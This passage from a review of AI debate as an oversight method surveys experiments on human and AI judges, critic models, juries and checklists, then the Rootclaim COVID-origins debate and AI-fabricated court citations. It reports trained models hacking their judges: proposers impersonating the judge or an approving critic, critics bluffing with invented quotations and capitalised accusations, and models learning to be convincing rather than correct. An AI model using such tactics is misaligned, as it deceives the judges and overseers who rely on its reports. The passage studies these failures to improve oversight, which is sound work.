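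Debate also seems to help more when it gives the judge missing information than when it has to change an existing belief, as Carro and colleagues suggest. People were right 84% to 88% of the time after the best debates about hidden stories, where a program had confirmed the quotations. They were right 70% of the time when debaters cited sources about COVID-19, 58% after short arguments about unfamiliar technologies, and 52% in the detective debates, where both sides accepted the same facts but disagreed about what they meant. These studies differ in too many other ways for this order to prove the point, but we would expect it if the opponent helps mainly by bringing out evidence.

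In one of the detective stories, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The culprit is Fiona, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence, such as the dents, to explain their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In a debate where the colonel's accuser had used the length trick, one judge chose the colonel because his pockets gave him a better opportunity. Across all four stories, judges who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%, but most of that difference comes from the necklace story. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

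### Random errors and shared errors

A judge who is right only 60% of the time may still be useful if the mistakes are random. When three such judges vote independently, the majority is right 65% of the time. With 25 judges it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 about 98%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. The theorem also shows that adding judges makes the verdict worse if each judge is wrong more often than right. For example, if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

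Judges' average accuracy does not show whether a majority vote will correct their mistakes. Suppose 25 judges each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. The majority will be right on nearly all 100 if the judges make their mistakes independently, but on only 80 if they all get the same 20 wrong. In the second case, adding a thousand more judges who miss the same questions would not help.

Training averages out random mistakes even with a single judge, because a debater's rewards accumulate over many debates. A judge who occasionally misreads a sentence will reward a given tactic about as often as penalise it, but one who consistently prefers long arguments will teach the debaters to write more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed this kind of judge hacking in training with AI judges.

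Debaters under this pressure will also look for the 20 questions that everyone gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the same argument about research written by AI systems, saying that optimisation concentrates the systems' mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The search is easier in debates that proceed by subclaims, because the debaters choose which subclaim the judge rules on. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win such debates. Carro and colleagues, discussing that paper, explain that the judge must then be reliable on the worst claims a debater can steer towards. But their own experiments, like the other three studies, measured average accuracy on questions the researchers had chosen.

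*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system is safe enough to use because debate training has made it honest. The argument requires good human input, meaning that the human judgments used in training must be good enough to reward honesty. Occasional mistakes need not violate this requirement, but a shared weakness that debaters can find and exploit would. Training could then succeed by its own measure, with debaters winning consistently, and still produce a dishonest system.

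### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of different kinds of people as a defence. Juries can help when judges make separate mistakes, and pooling verdicts did improve accuracy in the story debates by Khan and colleagues. But a jury can also do worse than a single judge. In the detective debates, only 29% of judges solved the story of a missing briefcase. If 25 judges with that success rate voted independently, the majority would be right about 1% of the time.

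Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining people's existing answers into small groups. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any of their methods with people. But most of this improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority vote added about one percentage point and a weighted one about four. Before the debate, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, and voting lowered accuracy further, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

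Weighting votes by confidence works only if confident people are more often right. They were in this experiment, where judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, especially when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. Weighted voting would also give debaters a new incentive to make jurors feel certain, because confident votes would count for more.

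Letting jurors talk to each other did not help. Their accuracy was 63.0% before group discussion and 62.2% after it. Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that discussion can do harm when judges who are right give in to the majority. In seven-judge panels made up of copies of one model, 16.5% of the judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer, while only 8.6% of those who were wrong but outnumbered adopted it. In panels of different models, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may have come from those roles instead of the mix of models. Carro and colleagues did not observe the same pattern among people.

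After debates about COVID-19, mainstream and sceptical judges were right about equally often, at 71% and 69%. A mixed jury would be considerably more accurate, but only if the two groups were wrong about different claims. It would also multiply the human time each verdict takes.

### Training judges and giving them checklists

Another possible remedy is to teach judges to recognise tricks. In the detective debates, people who said they were familiar with a trick were just as likely to side with the debater who used it as those who were not. People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than others, and those who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who did not. However, people rated their own knowledge and experience, and having heard of a fallacy is different from practising on hundreds of debates and learning after each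 one whether the verdict was right.

Judges might first need to notice that something is wrong. After their verdict, 55% of people who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% of those who had read one without tricks. Only 30% could say which side had used the trick. The people who identified it chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. Recognising the trick may have protected them, or they may have found that side more biased because they had already rejected it.

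The forum post *Can we trust the judge* proposes using methods from cognitive science to study how judges make decisions in debate tests. It also describes a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues to keep Alice fixed while training Bob to find flaws in her answers that a judge might miss. Both could show developers judges' weaknesses before debaters learn to exploit them. But debaters will keep changing, so judges who have practised on today's tricks may not recognise later ones.

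Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which researchers have proposed to reduce intuitive errors by courtroom judges. Before deciding, a judge would have to assess the evidence, the logic and each side's answers to objections. They did not test this. The closest evidence comes from *Confirmation bias*, where half the participants received six AI-written questions to guide their research on each answer. Participants with the questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them. For the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Some participants worked through the list, found that everything agreed with GPT-4, and took this as confirmation. The questions came from the same system whose answers were being checked, so a fixed list written by someone else might work better. But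 a judge could not learn from a checklist that a later library report exists, and using one adds work to every verdict.

An opponent could do part of this work. If Alice writes that Sunday opening delivers "a robust uplift in circulation metrics", Bob can reply that she means 12% more loans in one report. The judge then only has to compare two sentences instead of looking out for every kind of trick. To test this, Liu and colleagues could take their existing debates, let the opponent rewrite its rebuttal after seeing the manipulated speech, and measure how much of the 8.6-point shift remains.

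## Experiments with AI judges: checking an argument or repeating it

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people could give, so the judge in a training debate will usually be another AI model. Earlier results gave some reason to worry about such judges. In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues reviewed in 2024, one debater often pointed out the flaw, but the judge still ruled for the other side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal examined how AI judges respond to objections.

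### Adding a critic

The experiment used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver infers from a few examples how one grid turns into another. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Neither debater has to defend an answer it believes is false. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so the critic has no hidden passage to reveal. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

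Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 75% but has detected no errors. F1 is calculated separately for each kind of verdict:

F1 = 2 × (correct verdicts of that kind) ÷ (all verdicts of that kind + all solutions that deserved it).

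This judge's F1 score is 150 ÷ 175, or 0.86, for approvals and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.43. A judge that approves 70 of the right solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is only ten points more accurate, at 85%, but its macro-F1 is 0.78.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Wrong verdicts: consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own checking, no critic | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
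|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19.5% → 12.1% | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 19.2% → 8.3% | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30.3% → 19.3% | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 18.1% → 16.9% | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.6% → 22.4% | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

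Debate clearly helped three of the five judges and made no significant difference to the other two. It helped mostly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. With the larger Qwen models, for example, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, while the share that rejected a right one stayed at about 3.5%. In training, reducing wrong approvals is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because a judge that approves a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

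The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions and ability. The original prompt told the Qwen judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to build its own test cases. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better in consultancy, and the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers also replaced the judge with a model as large as the debaters, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores with a critic barely changed in either case, so the critic was compensating for a weaker or badly instructed judge. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

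### When an objection is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain these results by saying that a critic must offer a "usable advantage". The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's words as a claim to verify.

The researchers measured the critic's advantage by comparing its accuracy in deciding whether to agree with a solution against the accuracy of a judge who saw only that solution. For the two pairs that gained nothing, critic and judge were about equally accurate. For the other three, the critic was more accurate, and the judge's score in debate came within three points of the critic's. Debate could therefore make a judge in these experiments about as accurate as the critic, but not much more accurate. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone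 was not enough to produce a gain.

To find out whether judges were verifying arguments, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of verdicts and answer a questionnaire about each, including whether the judge had done any derivation of its own. The rates in the table cover correct verdicts only. Where debate helped, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of these verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. Its verdicts were about as accurate with a critic as without, but with a critic it reached them mostly by restating what the debaters had said.

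No person checked Claude's labels, and each rate is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so differences of ten points mean little. The drop for gpt-oss is much larger.

On one of the programming problems, a critic helped a judge that was already checking. The program must build a tree with a given number of nodes, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a requested total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of two leaves counts as 1. The proposer's program refused only totals below 3, so it would print a tree for the impossible totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found no error and approved the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the lower limit was wrong. The judge then worked out the limit itself, made up a test case that neither debater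 had tried, and rejected the program.

The judge did some checking both times, but the critic changed what the judge checked. This fits the table, where the larger Qwen judge verified almost every correct verdict with or without a critic but made far fewer mistakes when it had one.

In a gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, and the right answer was 1. The critic named this input in its last speech but wrongly said the program would print 0. The judge wrote out a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence. Its table looked like the result of running the code by hand, but actually running three lines by hand would have settled the matter.

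Both pairs that gained nothing failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. A judge that checks every objection still has little to gain from a critic no better than itself. One could separate the conditions by giving the gpt-oss judge a much stronger critic and seeing whether the judge still restates the debate.

Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is difficult to separate the critic's advantage from general differences in ability. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results when AI judges with no assigned beliefs read their debates about little-known technologies. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. It also fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, though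 that drop could be chance (p = .068). Carro and colleagues did not measure how often these judges verified what they read.

### Checking badly

A judge can also do its own checking and get it wrong. In another Qwen debate, the program was correct and both debaters had described it correctly. The judge still rejected the program on the grounds that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented this. The judge then traced an example twice and got two different outputs, neither of which matched what the program prints. The researchers suspect that the instruction to build a counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one.

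Wrong approvals and wrong rejections tend to have different causes. In the code debates, judges that approved a wrong program had often only repeated the proposer's claims or rerun the examples in the transcript. In the puzzles, they had usually checked that the proposer applied its rule consistently, but not whether the rule was right. When judges rejected a right solution, they had generally worked hard but reasoned their way to a wrong conclusion.

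Critics also make both kinds of mistake. They endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of debates, depending on the pair. They objected to a correct one in less than 2% of the puzzles but in 3% to 11% of the programming problems. It is easier to make a false objection to a program plausible, because the critic can trace the code and leave out a step. In one debate, the critic forgot that a counter goes down at the end of each loop and concluded that the program would print −1. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

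That exchange also suggests why the rebuttals added nothing. For the three pairs where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and with the larger Qwen models, stopping there cost about a third as much as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend labelling answers with the cheaper arrangement of one answer, one independent critique and a verdict. They trained no models, so they could not tell whether rebuttals help in training, where the debaters adapt to the judge.

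### Training against a judge

Researchers had seen this adaptation with human judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), compared a model before and after training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Expert evaluators judged its answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. The researchers counted how often the evaluators approved an output, how often the outputs were right, and how often the evaluators approved a wrong one. They concluded that the training had unintentionally taught the model to convince people of wrong answers.

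In a debate, an opponent has a reason to expose those answers. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which reported the first gains in 2024. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic could keep a model from learning to fool its judge.

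In one experiment, researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems alone. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The same model played both proposer and critic. The proposer gave a solution, the critic gave one short critique, and the judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the proposer, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. In the comparison runs, the judge saw only the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one run where an answer checker replaced the judge.

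Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Its solutions began to include comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Training did not change the judge, but because the solutions it read had changed, its written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

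When there was a critic, the judge kept working through the solution and the objection step by step. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily in the runs without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in the runs with one. The proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

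The peak accuracies were close together. On new problems, the proposer peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer checker, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having the checker. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the checker. The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had a higher peak than the runs without a critic, but they acknowledge that this estimate is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

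The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more in practice. The reward was still rising when accuracy began to fall, so a developer who has no answer key and sees only the reward can't know when to stop. The changes that made training more stable also slowed it, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and the proposer learned from only half of each batch of examples.

The experiment also tested two ways of making the judge's work easier without a critic. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to fool the judge more quickly. When the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then dropped more steeply. The theory of debate emphasizes small steps that are easy to check, but here they did not help a judge that had no critic to point out which step to check.

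### Critics that learn to win

The critic's instructions described it as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but later it almost never conceded, because it received more reward for objecting. A second version of the instructions, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

In the library debate, Bob's silence about the 12% would count in Alice's favour. But a trained critic objects whether or not the solution is right, so the judge learns little from whether it objects. A judge that repeated such a critic would reject every solution. The judge can learn only from the content of the objection, which it has to check.

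The trained critics made some good objections, such as pointing out steps the proposer had skipped. They also quibbled over the wording of problems, for instance whether a number had to be real, which occasionally won them a few votes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, writing about the same experiments, describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and told the judge it must reject a solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

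In preliminary runs with no length limit, this behaviour ruined the training. The critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge, like many human judges, gave too much credit to length. The researchers then penalised critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, although critics became more aggressive at 150. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

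Some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits can keep a critic from explaining them. A critic that cannot explain a subtle error may do better by exaggerating an obvious one.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about dishonest critics, because developers will use only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. A proposer that expects such attacks has to write a solution that survives them. They also note that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution it has already seen. But they concede that bluster does not inspire confidence, and that limiting it may also keep out substantive criticism.

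An experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues compare with their own, supports part of this view. The critics trained in the experiment learned to beat a weaker judge with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. Both can happen if, for example, a critic's attacks lead the judge to reject 90% of wrong solutions and 70% of right ones. A right solution is then still three times as likely to win as a wrong one, so the proposer gains by being right. If the critic became persuasive enough to defeat both equally often, training would no longer reward the proposer for being right.

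The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why judge hacking got worse in one but not the other. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited how long it could reason. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the easier problems made that limit necessary, and that their own set-up is more realistic because both proposer and critic still had much to learn.

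### Rebuttals for a weak judge

Rebuttals did matter in training when the judge was weak enough. The DeepMind team repeated the experiment with a judge that had no private reasoning and fewer than fifty words for its verdict, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer quickly learned to fool this judge. When the team added a critic, it learned to bluff by making up quotations from the solution and accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. A reply made no difference for the normal judge, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

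The proposer's replies were almost as aggressive as the critiques, with bold text, capitals and accusations of their own. Still, the judge started examining the mathematics again, perhaps because two conflicting accounts of the same line gave it a reason to read that line.

In a further test, the team instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. During training, with or without a critic, the proposer stopped following the instruction and went back to solving the problems because that was the easier way to win. The researchers acknowledge that a model prompted to be wrong is a milder case than one with its own reasons to deceive.

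They also tested whether the critic struggled to find the truth or to convey it to the judge. In separate runs, they trained critics with the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. In either case, a model could develop an advantage over its judge and be unable to use it.

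### Making a judge commit itself

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that telling the judge to check everything is much less effective than it looks. Zhou trained small Qwen models on school mathematics. Each model wrote solutions, judged them without a critic or access to the correct answers, and then learned to prefer the ones it had approved. The share of solutions the judge approved rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share with right answers stayed at about 0.20.

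Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning at length. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, even if the judge approves everything. At an accuracy of 0.20, the gap could be at most 0.80, and it was 0.74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy was about 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that the trained model usually gets wrong.

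Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. A larger Qwen model accepted 77% of them, and a panel of three models from different companies accepted 55%, even though it approved an answer only if all three agreed. When Zhou used such a panel as the judge during training, the model learned to satisfy all three at once.

Zhou then compared two prompts for making a judge check a solution. The first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject it if in doubt, but the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong answers. The second required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and the judge approved 1.2% of them. The judge could see the proposed solution with both prompts. With the first, its calculation apparently shifted towards the answer it was supposed to be testing, much as the gpt-oss judge filled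 in its table with the result the program needed.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare exactly. The judge in this test solved 93% of the problems alone. On harder programming tasks, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because its solutions were mostly wrong. So the method works best on problems the judge can already solve, where developers need debate least. For questions the judge can't solve, it might help for the judge to work out just the disputed step before reading what either side says about it, but none of these researchers tested that.

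### Questions without an answer key

In mathematics and code, researchers can use the correct answers to tell whether a judge is doing well or has been fooled. Without those answers, the DeepMind runs that had no critic would have looked like steady progress. The experiments are good evidence that a judge can be fooled in this way, and that an opponent can prevent it for a time. They are weaker evidence about how well debate would work on questions without an answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound.

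In some ways, these tasks are unusually easy to judge. An objection to a program can name an input, and anyone who traces the program on that input will get the same output. In mathematics, a proof assistant could even replace the judge if the debaters wrote their arguments formally. Questions like whether the county's branches resemble this one can't be tested this way, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from merely plausible reasoning on them.

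In one respect, though, their judge had a harder task than it would in a debate about reasoning, because it had to decide whether the final answer was right. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so a judge that accepted the critic's objection might still have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In pilot debates on mathematics, by contrast, Elasky and colleagues saw a critic accept the central, unproved step of a solution, and grading against an answer key would count that critic as right because the final number was correct.

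The answer keys also have faults. The same team reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and its AI reviewers found problems in 57% of them. In one task, the program must list the dates in a range, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test requires nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. In earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, judges had appeared to approve 90% of wrong programs, which the researchers blamed on faults in the tasks rather than on debate.

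Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on a small sample with known answers before relying on it for a new kind of question, to see whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For questions where nobody has the answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in. That judge may be fooled too, since Zhou found that wrong answers that had fooled a small judge usually fooled a larger one. Experts could supply the verdicts for a sample, but they would need time to investigate each case, and their agreement would show only that they shared a view.

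The judges of code and mathematics also had everything they needed in the text in front of them. One of them would have to obtain the report before ruling on Alice's 12% figure.

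## Observed practice: what it costs to check sources

Outside experiments, people who judge an argument often have to find and read the sources themselves. Public debates and court cases show who does this work, how long it takes and which errors are missed. They have no comparison groups and often no agreed answers, so they are better evidence of the effort checking takes than of how accurate the verdicts are.

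### A $100,000 debate about COVID-19

Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates the probabilities of rival answers to disputed questions. It offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. If no future event can settle a bet, the two sides debate before judges both accept. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, challenged Rootclaim's conclusion that the virus behind COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. He argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at a Wuhan seafood market.

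The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. In each, both sides could present for an hour and a half and then answer questions for three hours. They exchanged slides beforehand, and the judges sent written questions. One judge, Will van Treuren, had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and the other, Eric Stansifer, had experience in mathematical virology.

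Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, written by the blogger who held the stakes in escrow, describes how the debate was judged. Each judge was paid $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, or roughly $50 an hour. Although each debater had an opponent to point out errors, the judges spent only about 15 of those hours on the debate itself and the rest on double-checking the debaters' claims and writing a decision. Both ruled for Miller early in 2024, in decisions of 10,000 and 30,000 words.

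### Ninety-two early cases

The date of the first infections mattered because the outbreak could not have started at the market if people elsewhere in Wuhan had caught the virus weeks earlier. Wilf cited a newspaper article about 92 suspected cases going back to November 2019. Miller replied that the 92 cases came from an investigation by the World Health Organization (WHO), which later rejected all of them.

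Readers argued about these cases again after the verdict, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* goes through the WHO findings. Hospitals had supplied records of 76,253 episodes of fever, flu and similar illnesses. Investigators found 92 that were compatible with COVID-19 and rejected every one on closer review. They traced 67 of the patients and found no antibodies, but they tested more than a year after the illnesses, when antibodies might have faded, so they did not rule out earlier spread.

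A judge who looked up only the article would have found the number 92, as Wilf said, but one who read the WHO report would have learned that its investigators had rejected the cases. To decide how much the negative blood tests add, the judge would also have needed to know how long antibodies last.

Other disputes were about whether to believe a source. Wilf's side relied on a British man in Wuhan who said he had fallen ill in November and later learned from a hospital that it was COVID-19. Miller answered that the story came from a tabloid months afterwards, that no scientific paper reported the case, and that the man had also claimed his cat died of the virus. After the debate, a reader raised a study that had found the virus in Brazilian wastewater from November 2019. Miller had found that this sample contained mutations that arose only late in 2020, which suggests contamination. Checking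 that the study existed and what it concluded would not have revealed this problem.

Miller made a mistake too, confusing two kinds of laboratory mice when explaining how a mutation might arise, and he admitted it during the debate. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was roughly his only mistake in 15 hours.

Critics challenged some sources only after the verdict. Miller had cited work by Pekar and colleagues, whose 2022 paper in *Science* concluded that the virus had probably entered humans twice, which fits the market account better than a single leak. *An Article in Science on Covid Origins Contains a Fundamental Error* argues that correcting a mistake in the paper's reasoning makes a single introduction more likely. *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable* (Weissman, 2026) disputes a second *Science* paper, which used the locations of early cases to trace the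 outbreak to the market. Weissman had already published an analysis favouring a laboratory leak, and neither critique settles the question. But a judge in 2024 who treated publication in *Science* as proof of reliability would have accepted both papers.

### What the verdict leaves open

Nobody can check whether the judges' answer was right. *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025) quotes a WHO report concluding that work to understand the virus's origins "remains unfinished". The article adds that the available evidence points to the market as the most likely source, without ruling out a leak. No second pair of judges read the same material without a debate, so the result cannot show whether the debate helped.

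The judges' agreement is only modest support for their verdict. Miller had estimated that an unbiased judge would side with him 80% of the time, so his chance of losing both votes was 4% (20% squared) if the judges erred independently. But they watched the same debate, and a persuasive error could have misled both.

Wilf thought something like this had happened. In the debate, he said that Miller "probably knows the best in the world on origins at this point". Miller seemed to have prepared slides for every challenge. Wilf now wants debates held in writing, so that memory and quick thinking count for less. Unlike Wilf and Miller, two copies of the same AI model would start out evenly matched.

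His other main objection was to how the judges combined the evidence. Miller claimed that if the virus had leaked, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would first appear at the market. Wilf thought an unusual feature of the virus's spike protein was just as striking. He says he could have put the chance of its evolving naturally at one in a million, but he used about 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his reasoning. Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complains that judges who could not decide between the sides ended up with a kind of average, which favoured the debater with the more extreme numbers.

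The judges said their calculations only supplemented their reading of the evidence, so the objection may not explain the verdict. But a debater could still exploit a judge this way, by exaggerating while the opponent allows for error. The calculations also show that people can disagree widely even after sources are checked. Astral Codex Ten compares six estimates of the odds, from the two debaters, the two judges and two viewers. The highest and lowest differ by 23 orders of magnitude, and even the estimates from the four people who had not taken a side differ by a factor of 50.

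### Rules that leave checking to the opponent

Rootclaim's standard rules for future challenges take most of this work away from the judges. The debate is mainly in writing and lasts more than a month, with the two sides taking 48-hour turns for the last 30 days. Every reference must give the page or section that supports the claim. The opponent is responsible for checking it, and the judges "will refrain from checking sources directly". Judges who need to know more ask the debaters.

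An exact page number saves time because the opponent doesn't have to search a 300-page report for one sentence. The ban on the judge opening sources is harder to defend. If Alice says that the figure on page 12 is for loans and Bob says it is for visitors, the judge could settle the matter by reading the page. Under these rules, the judge has to ask Alice and Bob instead, although Bob can paste in a picture of the page.

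References are also unlimited and do not count towards the word limit, but replies do. If Alice attached 40 references to a few paragraphs, Bob would have 48 hours to read them, and each one he disputed would use up some of his words. The limit on new text falls by 30% each turn, from 10,000 words to 7,000 and then 4,900, to stop either side from flooding the document. This restricts how many claims Alice can add late in the debate, but not how many sources she can attach to each.

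### Fabricated citations in court

Like AI debaters, lawyers in court support their arguments with sources and face an opponent who wants to discredit them. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes errors ranging from invented cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client.

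Invented cases are the easiest to catch. A US case citation normally gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so the opposing lawyer, a court clerk or a program can look for the case there. If that page belongs to a different case, the citation is wrong regardless of the brief's argument.

Many people still file material that AI systems have invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. That is an increase of about five a day. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. In Britain, the barrister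 Matthew Lee keeps a separate count of suspected and confirmed cases, which reached 100 in October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

These totals cannot show how often checking works. A decision enters Charlotin's database only if someone noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. An invented case that neither the opponent nor the judge looked up would not appear there, and nobody knows how many filings contain one. The rise could reflect more fabrication, more checking or both.

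Whoever finds an error first bears the cost of the search, though courts sometimes shift that cost to the side that made the error. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a California lawyer who relied on fictitious cases and rulings in three filings. The judge barred him from representing his clients in the case and ordered him to pay the other side's lawyers up to $10,000 in legal costs. A debate could similarly charge Alice for Bob's work whenever he exposes a false citation, which would also discourage her from attaching 40 doubtful references.

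### When the judge's own quotations are false

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss *In re CorMedix*, a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July, a lawyer for the company sent him a letter listing errors in his opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, they included misstated case outcomes and invented quotations, some attributed to other courts and some to the defendants. Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July and filed a corrected one in August.

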